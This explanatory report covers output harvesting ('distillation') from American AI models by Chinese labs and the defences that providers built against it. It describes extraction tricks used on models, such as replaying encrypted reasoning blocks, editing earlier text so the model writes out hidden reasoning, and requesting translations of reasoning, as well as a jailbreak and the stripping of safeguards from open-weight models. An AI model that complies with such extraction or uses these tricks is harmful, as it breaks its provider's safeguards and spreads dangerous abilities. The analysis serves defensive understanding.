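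Small experiments confirm that student models, at least weak ones, learn more from another model's reasoning than from its final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the student scored 0.76% at the start, 3.43% after training on questions and final answers, and 52% to 55% after training on the reasoning. On MATH, a harder test, it scored 1% at the start, 11% after training on final answers, and 12% to 16% after training on the reasoning. Compared with final answers alone, the reasoning added about 50 points on the easier test and 1 to 5 on the harder one. The starting score below 1% on GSM8K suggests that the model was failing to set out an answer at all, in which case some of the gain came from learning a format.

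These gains may shrink as students get stronger. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gave small models the opening of a teacher's correct solution and checked whether they could finish it. A student with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71% of the time, and one with 4 billion succeeded 92% of the time. Training students to match a slightly larger teacher's probabilities added 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics for the 0.6-billion model, but only 2.6 for one with 1.7 billion. This makes sense, since a student that can already finish the solution has less to learn from the rest of it. But outsiders seldom get a teacher's full probabilities, and Kimi K3 is hundreds of times larger than any of these students, so the trend can't safely be extrapolated to it.

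Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) made the most useful attempt to convert the savings into computing power. It first compared ordinary models with the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. To reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute. On MATH, they needed several orders of magnitude less. Epoch AI distrusted these figures because they varied so much between tests. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for example, scored 83.9% on MATH against R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on GPQA against R1's 71.5%.

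Epoch AI therefore looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. From this limited evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. By its figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation hypothetically made each unit of compute go four times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times.

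A lab that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments, and so should use a larger share of its research computing for final training runs. Epoch AI tested this with spending figures that MiniMax and Zhipu published before going public. MiniMax used a larger share for final runs, as expected, but Zhipu did not. With only three companies in the comparison, Epoch AI called the evidence inconclusive. Even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of distillation, because a lab can also avoid experiments by reading published research.

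### Whether Chinese labs could have kept up without it

Those who argue that copying is decisive start from China's shortage of chips, which they think copying helps to offset. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. CNAS argues that the benefits of distillation also compound. A model that has learned from a stronger model's solutions can solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder problems and produces better training data for its successor. Other Chinese labs can then distil that model without contacting an American company. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, adds that as AI does more of the research, copied abilities give a lab a better starting point for developing new ones.

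CNAS also argues that the accused companies are competent and face fierce competition, so "it would be a remarkable strategic error" for them to run these campaigns without benefiting. That is a good reason to think the labs gain something, but it doesn't show that they gain a lot. Harvesting costs little, so a campaign could easily be worthwhile even if it saved only a few weeks of work.

Beren replied that labs mostly use harvested answers to get a model started on a kind of problem, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Another company's text does not help at that stage, and he thinks it does harm, because the model has to learn from what it would have written itself. A lab without another company's model to learn from could sample many attempts from its own model, keep the correct ones and train on those. This takes more computing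 power, which Chinese labs lack, but R1-Zero showed in 2025 that a model could learn to reason without worked examples. Beren thinks the real difficulties are building varied practice tasks and building graders that a model can't trick.

A November experiment gives rough numbers for this disagreement. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small student model attempted long tasks and could consult a teacher model whose internal workings it could not see. The student reached 59.8 points with the full method, which used the teacher's advice to score the student's own attempts, and 55.4 when trained to imitate the teacher's replies. It reached 52.1 when it learned only from its own verified successes, without a teacher. The teacher therefore added 7.7 points with the full method and 3.3 with imitation. A lab would want those gains, but the student reached most of its score without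 a teacher.

In August, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He still saw a use for it when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. He added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that teams building open models had struggled to switch to stronger teachers. He also thought Fable 5 came out too late to have been used as a teacher for Kimi K3, which matches Moonshot's defence on that point.

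If distillation matters mainly as a shortcut, cutting it off should hurt labs only temporarily. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts this and expects independent labs to suffer most, because companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance have large stores of data from their own products. CNAS had treated China's weak industry for expert-written data as a sign of dependence on American models. Interconnected and Beren both respond that such an industry would grow quickly if the labs needed it.

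Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, after American labs had tightened their defences, so it looked like a test of how much the company's models owed to copying. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, called this the most direct counterexample to the theory that Chinese models depend on distillation. He also cited Moonshot's statement that K3's improvement came from its own architecture, including a new optimiser and attention design.

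The result counts against the strongest version of the theory, that progress stops as soon as labs can no longer copy answers, but it isn't a clean test. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot made 23 million exchanges between May and July, well before the October release, and some harvesting may have continued despite the defences. A lab can't copy an attention design from Claude's answers, but it can train a model with an original design on them. Delayed releases are also inconclusive, because a shortage of chips could explain why some Chinese releases slipped in November as well as a shortage of answers could.

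The White House memo treated distilled models as inferior to the models they were distilled from. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. If a distilled model outperforms all the models it learned from, the lab's own training must have contributed.

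### Why the gap doesn't reveal its cause

Estimates of how far the rivals trail depend on the models and the tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, and in October it estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone. It also finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

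The measured gap between open models and the frontier can double depending on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. A lab can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, and a student model trained on a teacher model's answers to similar questions would get the same advantage.

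None of these figures shows why a lab is behind. Suppose two labs are both five months behind, but one copied nothing and the other would have been nine months behind without heavy copying. The published gap would be the same for both and would not show the four months the second lab gained by copying. The same problem arises with the two open models in Raschka's comparison. Amazon can get far more advanced chips than Moonshot can, yet its model trails by nearly twice as long. Copying could explain that, but so could better research at Moonshot or less effort at Amazon.

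CNAS looked for stronger evidence of distillation's effect and did not find it. Chinese models come closer to American ones on practical software problems than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern if programming is easier to copy, but a company with few chips might also concentrate on programming because customers pay for it. CNAS writes that measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the harvested answers. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the base model nor the data.

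### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

According to ASIS International, the White House memo also warned that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* makes the more cautious claim that copied models "may not retain" the originals' guardrails.

A student model normally starts with none of its teacher's safeguards, mostly because it never receives them rather than because someone strips them out. Some safeguards are filters that run on the provider's own servers, so they are not passed to the student. Others are refusals that the teacher learned in training. A student can learn these only from examples, and developers usually delete refusals from the data they harvest. The student's developer then has to decide whether to train in new safeguards.

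An experiment by the AI company CTGT supports this, although it tested censorship and ran in the other direction, from a Chinese teacher to American students. In CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, the DeepSeek teacher had a bias of 45 points on paired political questions, and every student trained on its answers stayed within 1 point of its starting score. CTGT expected this result because the training data contained nothing politically sensitive about China and the teacher and students began from different parameters. By the same reasoning, a model that learns programming from Claude probably won't learn to refuse the questions about weapons that Claude refuses, but it may keep whatever refusals it already had.

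Some Chinese models do have weak safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, under a common jailbreak, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. But a model with little safety training would get the same score whether its developer had copied the training data or written it. To isolate the effect of copying, an evaluator would need two versions of one model, one trained on Claude's answers and one on other data of similar quality, both given the same safety training afterwards.

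Most of the recent alarm is about powerful models that anyone can download, which is a separate issue from copying. The House chairmen reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. They wrote that its safeguards "can be stripped away for a few thousand dollars in compute". Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which Zhipu's GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

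The danger the chairmen describe comes from publishing the parameters of a very capable model, and a ban on distillation would not remove it. Even if Zhipu had built GLM 5.3 without any answers from Claude, anyone could still download it and train its refusals away, as they could with an open-weight model from OpenAI or Amazon. If Zhipu had copied Claude heavily but kept the parameters on its own servers, it could filter requests, ban attackers and fix faults after release.

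Copying could still bring that danger forward. Zhipu allegedly harvested cybersecurity answers from American models. If those answers gave GLM abilities that Zhipu would otherwise have needed another six months to develop, attackers got those abilities six months early. Only Zhipu could check this, by retraining the model without those answers.

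## October 2026: how labs now block harvesting

American labs now work much harder to keep their models' answers out of rivals' training data. On 12 October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by "around 90 to 99 percent". OpenAI described similar defences in November. These defences include rules about who may hold an account, systems that look for accounts working together, and limits on how much of the model's reasoning a customer can see. Researchers have also tested ways to alter a model's replies so that a student model learns less from them.

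### Who may hold an account

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and OpenAI has blocked API requests from there since July 2024. But a rule about location doesn't stop a Chinese company from buying access through an office in Singapore. So in September 2025 Anthropic also barred any organisation, wherever it operates, if companies based in countries Anthropic doesn't serve together own more than half of it, directly or indirectly. For example, a Singapore start-up that is 60% owned by a Beijing company can't use Claude, even if all its employees work in Singapore.

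Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity before using some of its most advanced models. A representative submits a government ID from a country that OpenAI serves, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Anthropic counted more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak of Alibaba's campaign. Verifying that many separate organisations with OpenAI at once would require IDs from more than 3,500 people.

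Anthropic checks identity more selectively. In February it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said distillers exploited most often. By September it could also require any user to prove their identity if their account showed signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check.

These rules make access more expensive, but they can't shut out a determined buyer. Anthropic reported that proxy resellers use false identities, stolen payment cards and API keys stolen from legitimate companies. A stolen key is especially useful because its owner has already passed the checks. Account rules also can't stop a lab that gets transcripts without contacting the provider. Anthropic wrote that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had collected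 them from apps and routing services that recorded their users' exchanges.

### Finding accounts that work together

Once an account is open, the provider looks for signs that it belongs to a larger operation. Anthropic uses metadata and irregular activity to identify accounts run by resellers. It then tries to trace them to one organisation and ban them all together, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. Even a large ban may not stop the activity for long. When Anthropic removed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

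The speed of bans matters as much as their number. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's October measures outside the company's own post. It reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. At the peak rate of Alibaba's accounts, about 860 exchanges a day, an account would collect only about 70 exchanges in two hours, so the distiller would need many more accounts to gather the same amount.

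OpenAI has banned between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week this year for violations linked to distillation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an AI-written news brief. A high number of bans could mean that OpenAI catches most distillers, or that distillers replace banned accounts so cheaply that the bans hardly affect them.

Anthropic also screens individual requests with a classifier trained to recognise attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The classifier works in two stages. In a typical two-stage design, a fast first check covers all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. 许 reports that the classifier has stopped requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it between particular tags. Distillers had used both tricks in the campaigns Anthropic described in September.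 Anthropic says the false positive rate is below 0.1%, and it imposes stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying.

### Hiding the reasoning

Most of the new defences protect reasoning traces. Anthropic tested how much these traces help student models by training them on Claude Opus 4.8's output. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

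The significance of that 8.6-point gap depends on the student's score before any of this training. If it started at 70%, replacing the full traces with summaries would remove more than four-fifths of the benefit. If it started at 50%, it would still get about 70% of the benefit from summaries, and hiding the full traces would be only a partial defence.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for full traces. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, first by fine-tuning and then with a little reinforcement learning. Students that had seen exact traces outperformed those that had seen high-level summaries. Both companies have a commercial interest in justifying hidden reasoning, but their results agree with earlier experiments in which students learned more from a teacher's reasoning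 than from its final answers.

Anthropic gives another reason to protect reasoning traces on every subject. It found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. Protecting only the traces about weapons or hacking would therefore leave much of the risk.

Hiding the reasoning is harder in a long task because Claude uses its earlier reasoning in later steps. The API sends that reasoning to the customer in an encrypted "thinking block", and the customer's software sends the block back with the rest of the conversation in each new request.

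Distillers could extract encrypted reasoning without breaking the encryption. One method was to replay saved reasoning in new sessions, as Anthropic said Moonshot and DeepSeek had done. Another was to change the text before a reasoning block and get Claude to write out what the block contained. OpenAI had the same problem. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, said that operators had been extracting protected reasoning since the first week of July by manipulating the models' interactions, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

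Anthropic's main defense against harvesting is a check on the conversation's history, described in its developer help page *Preserved thinking*. The API now verifies that each thinking block comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that produced it. Suppose a customer asks Claude to plan a train journey to Leeds, and Claude returns a reply and a thinking block. If the next request includes that block but changes "Leeds" to "York" in the original question, the API returns an error. The developer can instead choose to have the API remove the block, in which case Claude answers without its earlier reasoning.

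This check doesn't stop a customer who leaves the history unchanged and adds a new message asking for the reasoning, so Anthropic also needs the classifier. Anthropic also restricts where a block can be used. Older Claude models can't read reasoning from newer ones, so a distiller can't have an advanced model solve a problem and then get a model with weaker safeguards to reveal how. On some models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account. This makes it harder for a distiller to move a collection of transcripts to new accounts after a ban, and it protects the private information in a block if someone shares or leaks a transcript.

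Anthropic introduced these restrictions in stages. In the table, new accounts are those that customers opened on or after 31 August 2026.

| Claude models | History check on new accounts | History check on older accounts | Only the creating or a linked account can use the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

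Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there. Established customers therefore didn't have to change their software immediately, but this left a gap, because distillers also use keys stolen from them. The history check on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 closes the gap for those models. It also applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, which resellers could otherwise have used to avoid it.

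OpenAI's version is similar, but O'Shei reports that if someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning that followed it, whereas Anthropic's returns an error by default. OpenAI also scans the arguments of tool calls, which are the fields a model fills in when it uses a tool, such as the search terms for a web search. A distiller might get the model to write its reasoning there. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an agent is going wrong.

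By February, Google was already showing users only summaries of Gemini's reasoning. In its threat report that month, it also mentioned real-time defences that can make a student model perform worse, but it did not explain how they work or how much they reduce harvesting.

### What the reported reductions measure

Anthropic's reported reduction of 90 to 99% applies only to reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" had become "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". This measure doesn't cover Claude's final answers, its code or the grades it gives to other models' work, all of which can help to train a student model. A distiller could extract far less reasoning while making as many requests as before.

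The range is also wide. If distillers had been extracting 100 billion reasoning tokens a month, a 99% reduction would leave them with 1 billion, while a 90% reduction would leave 10 billion. Ten billion is more than the estimated 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set, so it could still be enough to train a strong model.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and the distillers with the best new techniques are the most likely to avoid detection. If undetected distillers took another 20 billion tokens a month in the same example, the true reduction would still be large, between 70% and 79%. An outside estimate would have to come from the distillers' own records, or from signs that their later models had learned less from Claude.

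许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of paid requests from distillers. One trillion output tokens would cost $50 million at Fable 5's price, though input tokens and other Claude models are cheaper. If the 190 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total only 0.38 trillion tokens. Either those exchanges were much longer or the refused traffic extended well beyond them.

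OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI used a different measure, attacking its own models and recording how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) notes that these rates are averages over in-house tests. The second row comes from DoNews, which adds that OpenAI used six attacking models.

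| What the attack tried to extract | Success rate before the new defences | Success rate with GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first row compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. More than half of the test attacks on earlier reasoning worked on GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model that was only two months old.

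The new rates are very low, but an average of 0.2% could arise in two ways. Every technique might work once in 500 attempts, and a distiller would waste almost all its requests. Or one technique in 500 might work every time, and a distiller that found it could use it until OpenAI noticed. The second possibility is realistic, because the lab that tried more than 12,000 techniques on Claude was looking for the few that worked. At a success rate of 0.2%, the same search would produce about 24 successes.

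OpenAI's tests therefore can't show how much reasoning distillers still obtain, and Anthropic's count can't show how its defences would handle an attack nobody has tried on Claude. An independent tester could make the results more comparable by running the same attacks on both companies' models.

### Making the answers worse to learn from

Hiding a model's reasoning also hides it from honest customers. A provider could instead show a reasoning trace that people can follow but that makes poor training data, similar to what the three American agencies recommended in September for suspected distillers.

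Savani and colleagues proposed one such method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. It changes how the teacher picks each token. The provider first uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student, and estimates how much worse the stand-in would become if it trained on each possible next token. Call that harm Δ_t. At ordinary sampling settings, if the teacher would normally choose token t with probability q_t, its new probability is

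q′_t = q_t exp(λΔ_t) / Σ_s q_s exp(λΔ_s)

where λ sets the strength of the defence and the sum runs over all possible tokens s. The table applies this to the pen example, where the reply has reached "12 pens make" and "3" would be a mistake. The harm values are invented.

| Next token | Harm to the student, Δ | No defence, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
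| four | 1 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Choosing "four" does not harm the customer. But the chance of a mistake rises from 2% to 28% as the defence gets stronger, and a long trace has thousands of such choices. Tokens that would disrupt a student model's training would often also cause errors in the teacher model's next steps.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling significantly reduced the teacher's accuracy. At settings strong enough to protect the teacher, it also often produced unnatural or incoherent text. They proposed letting the teacher finish its reasoning normally and having a second model rewrite the trace before the customer sees it. The rewritten trace must keep the correct answer and still make sense.

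The difficulty is finding an instruction that makes the second model do this well. Ma and colleagues had another language model propose instructions, and scored each instruction p by the damage it did to a group of n stand-in students:

f(p) = (1/n) Σ_S [accuracy of S after clean traces − accuracy of S after rewritten traces]

If one student falls from 60% to 30% and another from 50% to 40%, the score is 20 points. The language model uses the earlier instructions and their scores to propose better instructions, and the process repeats.

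The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the students were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. With the best rewriting instruction, students scored below 20% on both math tests, GSM8K and MATH. Ma and colleagues report that student accuracy fell by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original traces. Rewriting reduced accuracy more than antidistillation sampling did, and stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones.

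The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the model that rewrote its traces, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. That model has about 17 times as many parameters as the teacher. Anthropic and OpenAI have no similarly larger model to rewrite their best models' traces, so they could hope at most to keep accuracy the same, and they would have to pay to run a second model on every trace.

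Ma and colleagues tested two countermeasures that a distiller might use against the method: paraphrasing the rewritten traces and giving more weight to their most informative steps. Both made the student models do even worse. But these models learned only by imitating the traces. A lab that uses Claude to grade its own model's attempts, or to write practice tasks, does not depend on the quality of Claude's reasoning text in the same way.

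A distiller could also notice the damage by testing a small student on a sample of the answers. The American agencies wrote that Chinese companies already run software to check replies for this kind of interference. A distiller who found it could discard the answers or switch to another provider. Altering replies would still waste some of the distiller's time and money, but doing it widely would be risky, because customers who read a trace to check the model's work would unknowingly see reasoning that the provider had deliberately made less instructive.

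### Sharing warning signs

Strong defences at one company can push distillers to another, as when Zhipu turned from Fable to models that its employees judged to have weaker safeguards. In October Anthropic urged other developers, platforms and companies that run models for customers to build their own defences. It acknowledged that they often have an incentive not to, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

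Sharing what each company has seen takes fewer resources. Anthropic wrote in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and DoNews reports that OpenAI shares indicators of attacks with the industry. A useful indicator might be a network address, a payment pattern or the wording of a prompt that appears in thousands of requests. Cloud providers can add information that a lab lacks, such as who rents the server sending the requests. Recipients still need to check each indicator against their own records.

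Such exchanges between competitors probably carry little antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, partly because the information is technical, unlike prices or business plans. A list of suspicious addresses fits that description fairly well, especially if each lab decides for itself whom to ban.

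Agreements about what to do with the warnings would be riskier. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to refuse service to a named start-up, the start-up could call it a boycott by companies it hoped to compete with. If they agreed to stop showing customers full reasoning, they would be jointly making their products less informative when competition might otherwise push one of them to show more. Each company can lawfully make the same choice on its own. Even under the Senate bill proposed in July, a court might have to decide whether an agreement served security or kept a competitor out.

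## What the blocks cost legitimate developers

Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences against harvesting also affect developers who have never trained a model. Some have to rewrite working software or pay for requests that a filter wrongly blocked, and others cannot open an account. Anthropic describes several of these problems in its own instructions to developers, so there is little doubt that they exist. It is much less clear how many people they affect, because the evidence comes from scattered user reports, some of them anonymous.

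### Changes to working software

Anthropic's check on a conversation's history also blocks edits that developers make for ordinary reasons. For example, when a coding agent's conversation with Claude grows to 200 messages, the agent's software might save money by replacing the first 150 with a one-page summary, a step called compaction. The later thinking blocks then no longer follow the messages that produced them, so the API returns an error and the agent stops. Anthropic thinks compaction is probably the most common reason developers will have to change their software. Adding reminders to earlier messages or changing an agent's tools partway through a task can cause the same error.

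The developer can switch to Anthropic's compaction feature, which is still in beta, or have the API drop the affected thinking blocks. Dropping them keeps the agent running, but Anthropic warns that it can "significantly increase output tokens", which the developer pays for. The developer does get some benefit from leaving the history unchanged, because the API can then reuse earlier work, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

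Deleting private information from a conversation can also remove much of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic tells developers who delete a secret or personal data to remove every thinking block after the point where that information first appears. If a user gives a phone number in the second message and later asks the developer to delete it, Claude loses nearly all its earlier reasoning. The rule is sensible, since the reasoning might repeat the number, but the developer can't check whether it does because the blocks are encrypted.

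Because the check applied to new accounts first, a start-up that opened its account in September had to adapt its software for Claude Opus 5.5, while an older competitor did not. People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, don't have to do anything either, because Anthropic handles the thinking blocks for them. This gives Claude Code a small advantage over agents that other companies build on Anthropic's API.

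### Paying for a refusal

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of request that its filters can block. Two concern rival models, covering requests to reproduce Claude's reasoning and requests for help developing competing models. Anthropic charges for a blocked request in either category, even if Claude has written nothing, and counts it towards the customer's usage limits. Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* records an earlier rule under which such refusals were free and didn't count towards the limits. 许 reports that Anthropic restored the charges on 24 September for filters with a false positive rate below 0.1%.

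An honest developer can easily trigger the reasoning filter. An insurance company might ask Claude to assess claims and return each decision with a field labelled "reasoning", so that staff can check it. Anthropic lists such a field as a common cause of refusals. The wording that triggers the filter may also be in a tool description that someone else wrote. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result. It doesn't recommend another model for retrying the request, so the developer has to find the wording that caused the refusal.

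At an assumed price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 10,000 tokens costs 10 cents. If the insurance company's software sends 5,000 of these requests overnight, the company will owe $500 without receiving any decisions. When the filter for competing models blocks a request and another model answers it, the customer pays for both attempts.

Anthropic says it charges in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. At the same assumed price, the lab that tested more than 12,000 tricks on Claude would have paid about $1,200, which would hardly deter it. The charge matters more to a distiller that sends millions of requests and has most of them blocked. But if the distiller uses a stolen API key, the key's owner is billed.

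Anthropic charges for early refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives, so it doesn't charge for them in its cybersecurity category. The principle is fair, though it depends on Anthropic's own measurements.

### What a rate of 0.1% counts

A false positive rate is normally the share of honest requests that a filter blocks. To calculate it, Anthropic has to decide which requests were honest. If its reviewers treat the insurance company's "reasoning" field as an extraction attempt, they will count that refusal as correct, even though the company had no interest in training a model. The rate also counts individual requests, so it doesn't measure how often Anthropic wrongly closes an account.

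The effect of a small error rate depends on how many requests it applies to. Suppose honest customers send 100 million requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks the full 0.1%, or 100,000. Distillers send another 3 million, about the daily peak that Anthropic reported for Alibaba, and the filter catches 90% of those requests. The table shows what happens if the distillers send fewer requests while everything else stays the same.

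| Harvesting requests a day | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2.7 million | 100,000 | 96% |
| 300,000 | 270,000 | 100,000 | 73% |
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 100,000 | 21% |

The filter blocks the same 100,000 honest requests in every row, but they make up a larger share of all blocked requests as the filter succeeds and there is less harvesting left to block. It stops 27 harvesting requests for each honest one in the first row, but blocks nearly four honest requests for each harvesting one in the last.

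That is a reason to treat blocked customers more gently, but not a good reason to switch the filter off, since the distillers might come back. When the share of correct blocks falls from 96% to 21%, the assumption that a blocked request came from a distiller goes from usually right to usually wrong, and charges or account bans based on it become much harder to justify.

It is uncertain which row is closest to the truth. In October, according to Reuters, Anthropic announced a 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning, not in requests, so the first row may still apply. Other detection methods may also make more mistakes. *The Hydra Account Problem*, by Didit, a company that sells identity checks, cites a study whose method caught every pure attacker in a small test but flagged 0.3% of harmless queries. At that rate, the same 100 million requests would produce 300,000 wrong blocks.

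The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Software sends the same standing instructions with every request, so if those instructions trigger the filter, they may do so almost every time. Most of a small company's requests could fail while thousands of other companies never see a refusal, and the average would still be 0.1%.

### Accusations against a customer

A wrong accusation can do more harm than a wrongly blocked request, because it could shut down a company's product. On 24 November an anonymous user of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, asked how a company could prove it was not distilling Claude. According to the post, Anthropic had accused the user's company of collecting answers to train a model and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The user said the company didn't train models and suggested that its automated tests might have looked suspicious.

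Nobody has confirmed the story. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), from a German technology site, notes that the user did not publish Anthropic's message or return to the discussion, and that Anthropic had not commented by 26 November. But the alleged mistake is plausible. Companies commonly run regression tests, which ask an AI product the same questions after every change to check that its answers haven't got worse. A company that runs 2,000 test questions ten times a day would send 20,000 very similar requests daily and save every answer. That is over 20 times the daily average of Alibaba's accounts at their peak.

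Several people on the forum suspected a stolen API key instead. Anthropic's September report found that most stolen keys came from legitimate customers who had accidentally exposed them, for example in published code. If the key was stolen, Anthropic could have identified the requests correctly but been wrong about who sent them. Anthropic's terms still make the customer responsible for all activity under the account, and they exclude Anthropic's liability for the customer's losses during a suspension.

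KIberblick advises companies to use separate keys for testing and for live products, and to log what each key is for. This is good practice anyway, but a three-person company now has to keep records in case it needs to prove its innocence. Moving to another provider may not help, since OpenAI also forbids training competing models on its output.

### People the rules shut out

The false positive rate doesn't count people whom a provider excludes on purpose. A student in Shanghai who wants help with a physics project can't buy access to Claude, and neither can a Singapore start-up with a Chinese majority owner, even if neither would ever train a model. Anthropic defends its regional limits on security grounds, and the limits work as intended when they block these two. But they still harm the student, as a filter's mistake would.

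ChinaTalk found that resellers mostly serve ordinary Chinese developers, which suggests that many of them want access to the blocked models even though the reseller can see what they send. They can also use a Chinese model, which is a reasonable substitute now that the best open-weight models are only months behind the American ones. This limits the harm to them, but it also gives customers to the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying.

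Identity checks also exclude people who lack a government ID that the provider accepts or don't want to give one to an AI company. OpenAI's rule that each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days could delay honest work. A freelancer who uses the same ID to verify separate organisations for three clients would verify the third about six months after the first. These harms follow from the published rules, but the number of people affected is unknown.

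### Researchers

Safety researchers read reasoning traces to learn, for example, whether a model planned to cheat on a test or merely made a mistake. A summary may omit the one sentence that shows this. AWS's *Extended thinking* says that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, returned its full reasoning, but that customers who want the same from Claude 4 models have to contact their account team. That is easy for a large company, but a doctoral student may not have anyone to contact. Anthropic charges the same for reasoning whether or not the customer can see it.

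Researchers can still read complete traces from open-weight models. Those traces are enough to study many general questions about how models reason, but they can't show whether Claude in particular reasons honestly.

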